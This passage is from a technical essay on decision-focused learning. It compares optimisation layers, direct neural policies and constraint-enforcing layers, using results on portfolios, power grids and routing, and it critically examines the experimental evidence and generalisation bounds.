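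c(ẑ, y) + λᵀg(ẑ) + μᵀh(ẑ) + (ρ/2)V(ẑ).

The training loss includes the real cost c and a term V, weighted by ρ, that adds up the penalties for violated constraints. Each training example has its own multipliers, λ and μ, which a second network learns to predict.

The two losses can lead to different decisions when x leaves y uncertain. Suppose electricity demand in some hour is equally likely to be 1 or 2. The best schedule in hindsight is then 1 half the time and 2 the other half, so an output of 1.5 minimises the average squared distance from it. But if each unit of shortage costs 50 and each unit of excess costs 0.5, as in the grid experiment, the operator should generate 2. Training on the primal-dual loss leads to 2 because that loss includes these costs. For a similar reason, *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) trains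 its policies on the original objective instead of imitating "idealized labels".

### Portfolios

To control how hard y was to predict, Kotary and colleagues generated the features x by passing each y through a neural network with random weights. They used networks of one, two, four and eight layers, assuming that deeper ones are harder to invert. For the predict-and-optimise models, they tried predictors of four different depths and reported the best. All results are averages over 20 runs.

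In the first task, the model divides money between 50 assets. It maximises

yᵀz − 2zᵀΣz,

where y holds the assets' future returns and Σ measures how they vary together, so the second term penalises risk. The shares must be nonnegative and add up to one. The data are 12,000 samples based on Nasdaq prices from 2015 to 2019. The table gives the average regret in per cent, after the repair of any violations.

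| Layers in the feature map | Two-stage training | Decision-focused, exact optimisation layer | Direct network, Lagrangian dual loss | Direct network, primal-dual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.348 | 1.023 | 0.964 | 0.852 |
| 2 | 2.859 | 0.922 | 1.717 | 1.515 |
| 4 | 4.479 | 1.439 | 2.154 | 2.072 |
| 8 | 91.326 | 4.750 | 2.170 | 2.383 |

Two-stage training was best when the features were simple, the optimisation layer was best at two and four layers, and the direct networks were best at eight. Kotary and colleagues call their direct networks competitive with the optimisation layer up to four layers, which is a little generous because the optimisation layer's regret was 31% to 46% lower at two and four. But at eight layers, the direct network with the Lagrangian dual loss had less than half the optimisation layer's regret. DC3, a third direct variant that calculates part of the decision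 from the constraints, had regret between 2.1% and 2.7%.

The researchers also trained networks that received y itself instead of features. An exact optimiser given y would have had no regret, but the networks had about 1.3%. This is a measure of the regret that comes from relearning the optimiser, without the difficulty of prediction. It is rough, because both direct networks in the table had less regret than that with one-layer features. Still, it suggests that imperfect optimisation accounts for a good part of the 2.2% at eight layers. If the claim about data is right, this part should shrink as the training set grows, but Kotary and colleagues measured it at only one size.

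The direct networks were also faster, taking about 0.0003 seconds per decision with either loss in the table, compared with 0.005 to 0.007 seconds for the models with an optimiser.

### A nonconvex problem and a power grid

The second task was to

minimise ½zᵀQz + yᵀsin(z) subject to Az = b and Gz ≤ h,

with 50 variables, 25 equalities and 25 inequalities. The sine gives the objective many valleys, so a small change in y can move the best decision from one valley to another. With 2,000 training examples, two-stage training had a regret of between 23% and 38%, depending on the feature map. The direct networks had 9% to 10% with the Lagrangian dual loss and 7% to 11% with the primal-dual loss.

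*Predict-Then-Optimize by Proxy* had no optimisation layer for this task. For the 2024 version, the researchers built one by differentiating the fixed-point conditions of projected gradient descent. Its regret was between 104% and 130%, far higher than with two-stage training, and they attributed this to gradients that lead to poor local minima. This is good evidence for the direct approach, because even after the researchers had derived a gradient rule for the task, training with it made the decisions worse.

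The third task, AC optimal power flow, is to find the cheapest way for a grid's generators to meet demand. The laws of alternating current make the constraints nonconvex. The test grid had 54 generators and 118 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect, and the unknown quantities were the generators' costs. There were 8,334 training examples. The researchers could not include an optimisation layer, because the problem lacked the curvature that even an approximate gradient rule requires and solving it took too long. The regrets in the 2023 version, again in per cent, were:

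| Layers in the feature map | Two-stage training | Lagrangian dual, before repair | Lagrangian dual, after repair | Primal-dual, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.0009 | 0.0673 | 0.7958 |
| 2 | 1.409 | 0.0013 | 0.1016 | 0.9603 |
| 4 | 1.528 | 0.0071 | 0.4904 | 0.8543 |
| 8 | 2.474 | 0.0195 | 0.7470 | 0.8304 |

The repair step found the feasible operating point closest to the network's output. At two layers, it raised the regret from 0.0013% to 0.1016%. The lower figure was not achievable in practice, because a schedule that violates the constraints can cost less than any that satisfies them. Even after repair, the regret was about a fourteenth of the two-stage model's.

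The repair also took up nearly all the time the network had saved. The network took 0.0004 seconds and the repair 0.157, compared with 0.165 to 0.178 for solving the whole problem. The 2024 version repairs violations with Newton's method, which takes about 0.05 seconds and leaves a regret of 0.0748% at two layers. Its reported speed advantage is much larger, partly because solving the full problem took 2.6 seconds with a different solver.

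In the nonconvex task, the repair meant solving a convex quadratic program, which is easier than the original problem. Only the portfolios were simple to repair. The researchers set negative shares to zero and divided the rest by their sum. So in two of the three tasks, the 2023 models still solved an optimisation problem for each new decision. A policy can avoid repairs if its form guarantees feasibility. *Smooth Learning with Hard Constraints via Legendre-Regularized Policies* (Lin, Chen and Wang, 2026) proposes one that can approximate any continuous feasible policy, but it computes each decision by solving a regularised optimisation problem.

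### How much the direct networks had to learn

These results show that direct networks don't always do worse on the same data. They provide little evidence about sample complexity, because Kotary and colleagues used only one training set size per task. The crossover in the portfolio table comes from making the features more complex, not from adding training examples.

The portfolio data were also less scarce than financial data usually are. The researchers made 12,000 samples from five years of data, or about 1,260 trading days, by using each day nine or ten times with fresh noise. Unless they kept all copies of a day together when they split the data, the test set contained slightly altered versions of training examples. They also used regret on the test set to decide when to stop training the direct networks and the optimisation layer, which makes the results for both look better than they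 should. For the two-stage models, they used prediction error instead.

The features were noiseless functions of y, although reducing 50 returns to 30 features lost some information. In a real grid operator's records, by contrast, the same weather and day of the week can come with different demand. The choice between imitating hindsight decisions and minimising the real cost starts to matter with records like these.

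The losses also contain the constraints, which matters more for the claim about data. A network that exceeds a limit during training gets a penalty and a gradient that points back towards the feasible set. The primal-dual loss also contains the objective, and the Lagrangian dual loss uses solutions from an exact solver. The designer leaves the optimiser out of the finished network but puts much of the same knowledge into its training. The original argument relied on the assumption that a direct network would have to learn the constraints from examples, and these networks didn't have to.

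It is fair to train a direct network with constraint penalties, because anyone who can write down the optimisation problem can also write down the penalties. But the experiments show only that a network without an optimiser inside it can do well when its training includes the constraints. They don't test a network that learns only from a record of good decisions.

On the nonconvex task, the primal-dual network's regret was 7.5% when it received y itself and 7.6% when it received eight-layer features. This could mean that the network copes very well with complicated features, but a network that ignored its input and always output the same sensible decision would produce the same pattern. According to the 2024 appendix, the entries of y lay between 0 and 5 in this task, so every example favoured values of z where the sine is close to −1, and one fixed decision might have done quite well. The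 researchers did not compare their networks with a fixed decision.

In both the portfolio and the nonconvex task, the objective is linear in y, so an exact optimiser would choose the best fixed decision if the predictor ignored the features and always output the average y. If a fixed decision is good, a two-stage regret of 38% means that the predictor overfitted or that the solver stopped at a poor local optimum. Either problem would make two-stage training look worse than it needs to.

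### Faster predict-and-optimise models

Since 2023, other researchers have removed some of the computation needed to train through an optimisation problem, which weakens one reason for using direct networks. *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning for Linear Optimization Problems* (Berden, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a corner of the feasible set is optimal for a linear objective exactly when no neighbouring corner is better. The method finds the best corner and its neighbours for each training example once, before training. Training then only has to compare the objective values of these corners under the predicted coefficients.

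Wan and Liu (2026), in *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, don't need even those solutions. When costs are linear, doubling every predicted cost leaves the decision unchanged, while doubling every real cost doubles the regret. The direction of y therefore matters for the decision and its length matters for the stakes. Their loss fits the direction and weights each example by the length:

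‖y‖ · ‖ŷ − y/‖y‖‖².

It is no harder to compute than a squared error, and they report that it produces decisions about as good as those of the leading methods after a small fraction of the training time.

The optimisation layer in the portfolio experiment may also have been a weak baseline. *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (2025) argues that minimising the task loss directly through such a layer is ineffective, and reports better decisions from models trained on surrogate losses through the same kind of layer. Kotary and colleagues minimised the task loss directly, so a predict-and-optimise model may be able to improve on the layer's 4.75% at eight layers.

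These training methods still leave an optimiser in the finished model. Zheng, de Nijs and Lam (2026) removed it in *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning via Neural Optimization Layers for Edge Selection* by returning to the frozen imitation. One of their tasks is to find the cheapest round trip through up to 200 places when travel costs are unknown and depend on direction. They started the predictor from a least-squares fit, so that its outputs began near real costs, and rescaled the imitation's inputs. A simple procedure then turned the imitation's output into a valid round trip.

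With 200 places and the more nonlinear costs, two-stage training had an average regret of 178%, compared with 21% for the new method. The new method trained in about a minute and a half and produced a tour in 14 milliseconds. A model trained with Elmachtoub and Grigas's surrogate loss had a regret of 26% after 13 hours. The best of the older methods reached 16% after 11 hours, but took more than two seconds per tour because it used an exact solver. So a frozen imitation can work, although Zheng and colleagues list the drift of its inputs as a problem for future work.

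They also varied the number of examples from 128 to 2,048 on trips through 100 places. Their method beat two-stage training even at 128, and the gains from further examples shrank steadily. They didn't include a direct policy network.

An imitation of this kind has an advantage over a network that maps features directly to decisions when records are scarce. *Efficient End-to-End Learning for Decision-Making* points out that the imitation can be trained on invented values of y as well as recorded ones, because the optimisation problem is known. The direct network can't be trained this way, because an invented y comes with no x. A separate network can learn to imitate the optimiser without using any real data.

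Another benefit of estimating y is that the predictions can be passed to a different solver. Kotary and colleagues name the lack of such predictions as a disadvantage of their own method, which trains a network to output the decision directly. In the experiment with 200 places, passing the same predictions to the exact solver Gurobi lowered the regret from 21% to 14%.

Exact optimisation doesn't always help. In a second task, a traveller collected rewards within a travel budget, with uncertain travel costs. The learned optimiser had a lower average regret than Gurobi in 11 of 12 settings, for example 12.6% against 18.6% with 50 places. An exact solver plans right up to the budget limit using the predicted costs, so it probably does worse when those predictions are too low. The usual argument for building in the optimiser doesn't cover uncertain constraints like this one.

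### The bitter lesson

"The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, makes a more general argument against built-in structure. Sutton writes that over seventy years of AI research, researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but the programs stopped improving, and general methods that could use more and more computation overtook them. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

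For constrained decisions, the lesson favours direct networks. An optimisation layer encodes expert knowledge and uses a gradient rule that someone derived by hand for one class of problems. It may outperform a direct network when trained on a few thousand examples but do worse once data and computation are plentiful. The nonconvex task, where the hand-derived rule did more harm than good, is consistent with this.

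But a solver is also a general method that uses computation. Sutton names search and learning as the two kinds of method that keep improving as computation grows, and an optimiser is a form of search. The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of positions. On this reading, a predict-and-optimise model uses both learning and search, while a direct network makes decisions without search.

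The designer does specify the problem's costs and constraints by hand. These differ from the knowledge that failed in Sutton's examples, which was mostly theories about how people play chess or recognise speech. The foundation can fund exactly three projects, which is a fact about the task. The rules of Go are the same kind of fact, and AlphaZero's programmers supplied them before it learned to play by itself. Costs are less certain. A company's formula for the cost of a shortage is often a guess, so Sutton's warning applies more strongly to it.

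The lesson also concerns computation more than data. A program that learns Go by playing against itself can generate as many games as its hardware allows. The grid operator in Donti and colleagues' experiment had about 2,550 days of records to train on, and a faster computer would not have added any. A simulator could supply more days, but it would need a model of how demand depends on the weather, which is the relationship that had to be learned from the records.

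## The case for supplying only part of the structure

A designer can leave the optimiser out of a model and still keep part of its structure. In the funding example, enforcing the limit of three amounted to the whole optimisation, but in most problems enforcing the constraints and choosing the best feasible decision are separate tasks. A designer can build in the constraints and let the network learn to choose among feasible decisions, or build in more of the structure without the computation a full optimiser needs.

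*End-to-End Constrained Optimization Learning* (Kotary, Fioretto and colleagues, 2021) surveyed this middle ground when much of it was new. It distinguished between networks that predict solutions, models that use a solver as a layer, and solvers guided by a learned rule. The table lists six designs, roughly in order of how much structure the designer supplies.

| Design | What the designer supplies | What the model still has to learn |
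|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the loss | A correction during training when a decision breaks a constraint | The constraints, and which decisions are good |
| Constraint-aware layer | Feasibility | Which feasible decisions are good |
| Completion and correction | A way to solve the equalities and reduce violations of the inequalities | Good values for the remaining free variables |
| Network that follows a solver's steps | The objective, the constraints and the form of each step | Adjustments that make a few steps enough |
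| Learned rule inside an exact algorithm | The whole search and its feasibility checks | Which parts of the search to skip |
| Optimisation layer | The objective, the constraints and an exact search | The quantities that the problem needs |

The fourth and fifth designs replace or guide the optimiser, so they still need a predictor when y is unknown.

One reason to supply only part of the structure is that enforcing constraints often takes little computation, while an exact search can be slow. Enforcing them should remove most of a direct network's disadvantage if its errors are mainly constraint violations, but it won't help much if the network mainly chooses badly among feasible decisions.

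### Enforcing the constraints

A penalty acts only during training, so the finished network can still break a constraint on a new case. A constraint-aware layer prevents such violations. When the feasible set is simple, the layer can use a simple formula, such as softmax for portfolio shares. To keep a generator within its limits, the layer can apply a sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and multiply the result by the generator's capacity.

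Projection works for more complicated sets. It replaces the network's raw output with the nearest feasible decision. Finding that decision is also an optimisation problem, but it minimises the distance from the raw output and doesn't use the task's objective.

Suppose a network schedules a generator for two hours under the ramp limit |z₂ − z₁| ≤ 0.4, and its raw output is (0, 1). The two values differ by 1, which exceeds the limit by 0.6. The smallest correction raises the first value by 0.3 and lowers the second by 0.3, so the projected schedule is (0.3, 0.7).

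This causes trouble in training. Whenever the second raw output exceeds the first by more than 0.4, the layer computes their average m and returns (m − 0.2, m + 0.2). Adding 0.1 to the first raw output and subtracting 0.1 from the second doesn't change m, so it doesn't change the schedule. The derivative of the loss in the direction (1, −1) is therefore zero, whichever loss is used.

Suppose the best schedule is (0.6, 0.6) and the loss is half the squared distance from it. At (0.3, 0.7) the gradient of the loss is (−0.3, 0.1), which is the sum of (−0.1, −0.1) and (−0.2, 0.2). The layer passes back the first part, which lies along (1, 1), but blocks the second, which lies along (1, −1). Gradient descent therefore raises both raw outputs equally until they reach (0.1, 1.1), where the schedule is (0.4, 0.8). The remaining gradient lies entirely along (1, −1), so training stops, even though (0.6,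 0.6) is well within the ramp limit.

Rychener and colleagues call this the gradient projection problem. In their example, the feasible set is a disc of radius 1 and the best decision is (0, 0.5). If the raw output starts inside the disc, training finds the best decision. If it starts outside, it moves around the disc and gets stuck directly above the best decision, where the layer returns (0, 1). A real network learns from many examples at once, and those with feasible raw outputs may pull the others inside, so training doesn't always get stuck.

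Optimisation layers can have the same problem. In the earlier example of a machine with a capacity of 1, the layer projected the predicted demand onto z ≤ 1, so its gradient vanished when the prediction was above the limit.

### Scheduling around the wind

Rychener and colleagues compared the two kinds of layer on economic dispatch. An operator must cover a demand of 4 units with a wind turbine, which produces up to 2 units for free, and six generators, which cost between 15 and 30 per unit. Each unit of unmet demand costs 100. The operator sets the generators before knowing the wind power. The only constraints are the generators' capacities, so scaled sigmoids are enough to enforce them.

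The researchers compared three methods, training on 59,532 real ten-minute records from 2018 and 2019 and testing on the first three months of 2020. The first was a network with a constraint-aware layer that output the six generator levels directly. The second was a network that predicted wind power and passed the prediction to an optimisation layer. Both networks learned from the task loss. The third method was two-stage training with a least-squares forecast. The experiment doesn't include an ordinary network without either layer, though the paper describes one as an option. The table gives average costs when the operator gets new data every 10, 30 or 60 minutes, with the learned methods averaged over five runs.

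| Method | Information used | 10 min | 30 min | 60 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | Actual wind power | 60.7 | 60.7 | 60.7 |
| Assume no change | Last wind power | 65.0 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Constraint-aware layer | Wind direction | 72.6 | 74.1 | 74.6 |
| Constraint-aware layer | Current weather | 68.3 | 66.6 | 69.6 |
| Constraint-aware layer | Current weather and recent history | 67.1 | 77.1 | 79.8 |
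| Optimisation layer | Wind direction | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| Optimisation layer | Current weather | 71.3 | 72.5 | 69.3 |
| Optimisation layer | Current weather and recent history | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| Two-stage training | Wind direction | 348.4 | 348.4 | 348.5 |
| Two-stage training | Current weather | 281.4 | 280.1 | 278.7 |
| Two-stage training | Current weather and recent history | 304.6 | 277.7 | 277.5 |

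With current weather, the constraint-aware layer had lower costs than the optimisation layer at the two shorter intervals and about the same costs at 60 minutes. Its costs had a standard deviation of 3 to 4 between runs, so its advantage of 3 at ten minutes is uncertain.

The figure of 72.6 appears so often because most of the networks with optimisation layers had apparently learned to ignore the wind; running the generators as if there would be no wind costs 72.5. Rychener and colleagues attribute this to gradient projection, but another explanation fits at least as well. The optimiser's schedule responds to the predicted wind power over the turbine's whole range, so the layer shouldn't block the gradient there. However, the predictor ends in a function that keeps its output from going negative, and the derivative of that function is close to zero when its output is close to zero. A version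 of the network with a hard cut-off at zero cost 72.6 in all nine settings, while the version in the table, which has a smoother cut-off, did better in some of them. If this is the cause, the problem comes from one line of the predictor and reveals little about optimisation layers.

The two-stage costs look like a mistake. If forecasts stay between 0 and 2, the worst case is that the operator plans for full wind and gets none. The operator then pays 30 for two units from the cheapest generators and 200 for the two missing units, or 230 in total. Averages of 278 to 348 are only possible if many forecasts exceeded the turbine's capacity, perhaps because of mismatched units of measurement. Rychener and colleagues blame the squared error for treating overestimates and underestimates alike, but that can't explain costs this high. The experiment is therefore not useful evidence about two-stage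 training.

Giving the constraint-aware network recent history helped at ten-minute intervals, but at longer intervals it made the network perform worse than ignoring the wind. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, despite the nearly 60,000 records. They also describe changing the interval only in the test data, so if the history always covered ten-minute steps in training, the mismatch may have contributed.

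### Layers that preserve the gradient

Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, propose a layer without the flat directions of ordinary projection. The designer picks a fixed point u₀ inside the feasible set, called the anchor. The layer draws a line from the anchor to the raw output u and finds q, the last feasible point on the way. It then returns

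p = u₀ + r · (q − u₀),

where the factor r rises towards 1 as u moves away from the anchor. For the raw output (0, 1) and the anchor (0.5, 0.5), q is (0.3, 0.7), the same point as before. If r is 0.8, the schedule is (0.34, 0.66). Moving the raw output towards the anchor lowers r, which changes the schedule, so some gradient along (1, −1) survives. It still becomes very small when the raw output is far outside the feasible set.

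Schneider and Kuhn attached different layers to the same network and trained it to divide money among 11 assets, with at most 25% in each. They measured the Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its variability) after trading costs. It was 0.44 with ordinary projection, 0.60 with RAYEN, an earlier layer that moves infeasible outputs to q itself, and 0.70 with the new layer. In a second task, the network distributed a fleet of cars over 150 zones of a city. It met 72% of the demand for rides with projection, and 84% with the new layer and with each of the three other methods.

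All of these decisions were feasible, so the differences come from how well each layer let the network learn to choose. The portfolio results varied between runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.21. Two of the weaker methods, DC3 (0.25) and HardNet (0.46), were also at a disadvantage because Schneider and Kuhn had to adapt them to the 25% limit. HardNet's formula doesn't cover this kind of constraint set.

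The new layer can approach the boundary of the feasible set but never reach it. This is a weakness because, with linear costs, there is always a best decision on the boundary. In a test on quadratic problems with solutions on the boundary, the layer's relative regret was 6.4%, compared with 5.3% for RAYEN.

Other recent layers extend the range of constraints that a network can be guaranteed to satisfy. *CAffNet* (2026) handles any number of linear constraints that change with the features, even if some are redundant. *HardNet++* (2026) handles nonlinear constraints by repeated approximate projection, which converges to the feasible set under standard assumptions. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) presents a layer that guarantees a feasible output after any chosen number of steps, whatever network comes before it. But the layer's gradient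 can also vanish where the final decision doesn't change with the network's proposed output.

### Completion and correction

*DC3* (Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, 2021) divides the work of satisfying constraints into two steps. If a decision has 100 variables and must satisfy 50 equations, choosing 50 of the variables generally determines the rest. The network therefore outputs only 50 numbers, and the completion step solves the equations for the others. No formula solves the equations for a power grid, so DC3 uses Newton's method and computes the gradient by implicit differentiation, as OptNet does.

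The correction step handles the inequalities by taking a few gradient steps to reduce their total squared violation. It changes the free variables and adjusts the others so that the equations still hold.

Suppose two generators must produce 1 unit together and neither output can be negative. If the network sets the first output, z₁, to 1.2, completion sets the second to −0.2. The squared violation is (z₁ − 1)², which has a slope of 0.4 at z₁ = 1.2. With a step size of 0.25, correction lowers z₁ by 0.1, so the outputs become 1.1 and −0.1. The next step gives 1.05 and −0.05. Each step halves the violation and keeps the total at 1.

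The network trains through both steps, and its loss combines the objective with penalties for constraint violations. Donti, Rolnick and Kolter tested it on problems with nothing to predict. The network received the numbers that define each problem and had to find the solution, so any shortfall comes from having to relearn the optimiser. The first task used convex quadratic programs with 100 variables, 50 equalities and 50 inequalities. They trained the network on about 8,300 of the 10,000 examples.

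| Method | Average objective (lower is better) | Largest equality violation | Largest inequality violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | −15.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DC3 | −13.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Penalties only | −12.57 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| DC3 with correction only after training | −1.39 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Completion, trained to imitate solutions | −9.16 | 0.00 | 8.83 |
| The same, with correction after training | −14.68 | 0.00 | 0.89 |

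The network with penalties alone learned to satisfy the inequalities but not the equalities. DC3 satisfied both and still found better solutions than that network, though they were on average 10.6% worse than the optimum. On a nonconvex version with a sine term in the objective, the gap was 8.0%.

The third task was AC optimal power flow on a 57-bus grid. With about 1,000 training examples, DC3's schedules cost 0.22% more than the solver's on 97 of 100 test cases. On the other three, they appeared cheaper than the optimum because they slightly violated the constraints.

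DC3 was about ten times as fast as the conventional solvers on the two nonconvex tasks. On the convex task, it was about nine times slower than a good conventional solver, but this comparison generously assumes that the solver could work on all 833 test problems at once.

### Following a solver's steps

Many solvers repeat one simple step, and a neural network can have one layer for each repetition. Theory about networks whose structure matches an algorithm suggests that such a network should need fewer training examples.

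ProjectNet, from *Efficient End-to-End Learning for Decision-Making*, is based on projected gradient descent, which alternates gradient steps with projections, and adds a learned adjustment to each step. To save computation, it handles the constraints one at a time instead of computing an exact projection. For example, the three-hour schedule (0, 1, 0) breaks the same ramp limit of 0.4. Correcting the first pair of hours gives (0.3, 0.7, 0), and correcting the second pair gives (0.3, 0.55, 0.15). This schedule meets both limits, although (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) would have been closer to the original. In larger problems, correcting one constraint can break another, so the layer may need several rounds.

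The learned adjustments improved results on a matching problem, where ProjectNet's solutions were up to 12.5% better than those of projected gradient descent with the same number and size of steps.

The learned optimiser for round trips by Zheng and colleagues also works in rounds, but doesn't copy a particular solver. In each round it rescores every road based on the roads that currently score highest, so it can account for how the choices fit together. It trains on the objective and on penalties for broken constraints, so it needs no routing problems solved beforehand. It is given less of a solver's structure than ProjectNet and has to learn more of the search itself.

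### A learned rule inside an exact search

Shen, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *LORM*, made an early case for supplying almost all of the structure. Networks that mapped wireless resource problems straight to solutions needed up to millions of training examples, and Shen and colleagues wanted to train theirs with a few dozen. In their test problem, a mobile operator decides which radio units to switch on and how much power to transmit to each user, using as little electricity as possible while giving every user a good enough signal.

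Ten units have 1,024 combinations of switches. Branch and bound, the standard exact method, arranges them in a tree and fixes one switch at each level. At every node it solves an easier version of the problem, in which the remaining switches can be partly on, to get a lower bound on the cost of every solution further down that branch. If the bound is no lower than the cost of the best solution found so far, it prunes the branch. This never discards the only optimal solution, but most of the running time goes into proving that other solutions are worse.

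LORM replaces the pruning test with a small neural network. The network takes a few numbers, such as the power that a unit's connection consumes and how far the easier version of the whole problem would switch that unit on, and estimates the probability that the branch is useless. At the end of each surviving branch, a convex solver sets the transmission power exactly. If the search finds no feasible solution, the algorithm raises the probability needed for pruning and searches again.

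To train the rule, Shen and colleagues ran it on solved problems, labelled each node it reached according to whether the best solution lay below that node, retrained the rule and repeated. They used 50 training problems for each of six settings. On 50 new problems per setting, the average objective value was between 0.02% and 1.54% above the optimum. With ten units, LORM took about one second per problem, compared with 96 to 114 seconds for branch and bound.

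They also trained a direct network on 20,000 examples but left it out of the comparison because its solutions were infeasible. Donti, Amos and Kolter had also left out a direct network after the ramp-constraint failure of 2017.

The contrast between 50 and 20,000 exaggerates the saving. Each training problem produces a label for every node that the search visits, so 50 problems yield far more than 50 labels. The direct network also learned from heuristic solutions, whereas finding 20,000 optimal ones with branch and bound would have taken more than three weeks of computing. Shen and colleagues report only that the network's outputs were infeasible, so we can't tell how good its choices would have been with a constraint-aware layer.

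Shen and colleagues also explain the saving by arguing that deciding whether to prune is much easier to learn than the whole mapping from problem to solution. This explanation is a variant of the argument for optimisation layers.

Even a learned rule inside an exact algorithm can fail on unfamiliar problems. When Shen and colleagues trained such a rule on networks with 17 users and tested it on networks with 7, costs were 30% to 57% above the optimum. The search still guaranteed feasible solutions, but the rule had pruned the good ones. Ten unsolved problems of the new kind were enough to bring the gap below 3%, after the algorithm searched them more thoroughly than usual and learned from the best solutions it found.

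### Constraints or choices

Ordinary direct networks fail on constraints, and equalities are the hardest. An inequality usually leaves some room for error, but a network has to satisfy an equality exactly. More training data can make the error smaller but will almost never remove it. No number of examples can therefore be relied on to satisfy such constraints, and the designer has to add a completion step or something similar.

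However, decisions can satisfy the constraints and still be far from optimal. When Donti, Rolnick and Kolter left correction out of training and applied it only afterwards, the decisions were almost feasible but had an average objective of −1.39, when an objective as low as −15.05 was possible. When they also used correction during training, a 10.6% gap remained, entirely because the network chose feasible decisions that were not the best ones. On the power grid, the gap was only 0.22%, perhaps because any feasible schedule must generate roughly what customers use, which fixes most of the cost.

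Some of the bad choices come from optimisation error rather than a shortage of examples. Schneider and Kuhn tested several layers on quadratic programs with known solutions, again with the same network and data for each. When the solutions lay some way inside the feasible set, the average gap was 7% with ordinary projection, HardNet or DC3, 3% with RAYEN and 2% with their own layer. Most of the 7% was therefore optimisation error, since changing the layer removed it without any new data.

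The rest could be estimation error, which would shrink with more examples, but the DC3 experiments can't show this because they used only one training set size per task. LORM came within 1.54% of the optimum after 50 training problems, while DC3 was 10.6% away after 8,300. LORM's search still compares solutions by their real cost after training, whereas DC3 uses the objective only during training. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the results are what one would expect if a network needs more examples to learn the objective than to learn where to search.

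## Is the decision harder to learn than the quantities behind it?

The argument for optimisation layers assumes that decisions are harder to learn from the features than the unknown quantities are. This is plausible in the funding example, because a project's worth depends only on its own features, while whether it gets money also depends on every other project. A mediocre proposal can win in a weak year and lose in a strong one. But the decision is only a list of ten zeros and ones, which contains much less information than ten exact worths, so it isn't obvious which design should need more data.

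### Decision regions

In the smallest version of the problem, the foundation funds one of two projects. Each possible pair of values is a point on a graph, with the first project's worth on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis. The right choice depends only on whether the point is below the diagonal, where the first project is worth more, or above it, where the second is.

With ten projects and three grants, the space of possible worths has ten dimensions. Funding projects 1, 2 and 3 is best when each of them is worth at least as much as each of the other seven, which gives 21 inequalities. If a list of worths satisfies all 21, so does the same list multiplied by any positive number, and so does the sum of two such lists. The lists that satisfy them therefore form a convex cone, a wedge with its tip at the origin. Every possible selection has its own cone, and together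 the cones fill the space, overlapping only at ties.

The same is true whenever the cost is linear and the number of decisions is finite. A decision z is best when yᵀz ≤ yᵀz′ for every other feasible z′. Each inequality puts y on one side of a flat boundary through the origin, so the values of y for which z is best form a cone. The optimiser's output is constant inside each cone and jumps at the boundaries. A prediction only has to fall in the right cone, which is why overrating all ten projects by 5 points did no harm. Parmentier (2025) proves in *Learning structured approximations of combinatorial optimization problems* that if the predictor and the optimiser's objective are piecewise linear, the training cost is also piecewise constant in the model's weights, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

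### Counting decisions and counting rules

Neither design needs to see examples of every possible selection, because neither treats each selection as a separate category. Learning that way would be impractical for large problems, since there are 120 ways to choose 3 projects out of 10 but about 10.3 billion ways to choose 10 out of 50. A direct policy network for the larger problem has 50 outputs, and a scoring function with fixed weights determines the selection for every possible round.

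The amount of data depends more on how many different rules a model can express, where a rule assigns a decision to every case. A model with adjustable weights can express infinitely many, so theorists count only those that differ on the n training examples. The Natarajan dimension, D, limits this number. It is the size of the largest set of cases where we can pick two different decisions for each case and the model can produce every combination of those picks. With K possible decisions, the model can produce at most (nK²)ᴰ different lists of decisions on n examples. The logarithm of this limit is D ln(nK²), so K matters only through ln K, which is 4.8 for 120 selections and 23.1 for 10.3 billion.

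El Balghiti, Elmachtoub and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization Bounds in the Predict-then-Optimize Framework*, turn this count into a bound on regret. They assume a linear cost, a known feasible set with finitely many corners, and independent examples. Let ω be the largest possible regret. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true average regret of every model in the family exceeds its average on the training examples by at most

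2ω √( 2D ln(nK²) / n ) + ω √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

For a linear predictor with p features and d unknown quantities, they show that D is at most pd, the number of weights.

Suppose the larger foundation records five numbers for each of its 50 projects, or 250 features. A linear map from these features to 50 scores has 12,500 weights. If each score depends only on the project's own five numbers, the map has 250 weights. If all projects also share the same weights, it has five. The proof for linear predictors also covers these smaller models, so D is at most the number of weights in each case. The table shows how many past rounds are enough, under the bound, to keep the gap below a tenth of ω with 95% probability.

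| Problem | Weights | Possible selections | Sufficient number of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10, shared weights | 5 | 120 | 91,000 |
| 10 of 50, shared weights | 5 | 10.3 billion | 246,000 |
| 10 of 50, separate weights for each project | 250 | 10.3 billion | 12.6 million |
| 10 of 50, every feature affects every score | 12,500 | 10.3 billion | 665 million |

These figures are unrealistically high because the bound must hold for the worst possible data. The ratios between them are more useful. Although all four models contain the same optimiser, going from 120 possible selections to 10.3 billion multiplies the data requirement by 2.7, while removing the restrictions on the weights multiplies it by 2,700.

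### What the optimiser saves

A direct policy network can share weights too, by applying one small scorer to every project. It also needs a cut-off above which a project gets money. A fixed cut-off might fund 15 projects in a strong year and 4 in a weak one, so the cut-off has to depend on all 50 scores. In this example, learning that dependence is the only task the optimiser removes.

In other problems the optimiser contributes three things that a designer could supply separately:

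| Knowledge | In the funding example | How a direct network can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints | Exactly ten grants | From a constraint-aware layer, in most problems |
| Objective | The total worth of the chosen projects | From the task loss, during training |
| Exact minimisation | Sorting the scores and taking the top ten | Only by learning to imitate it |

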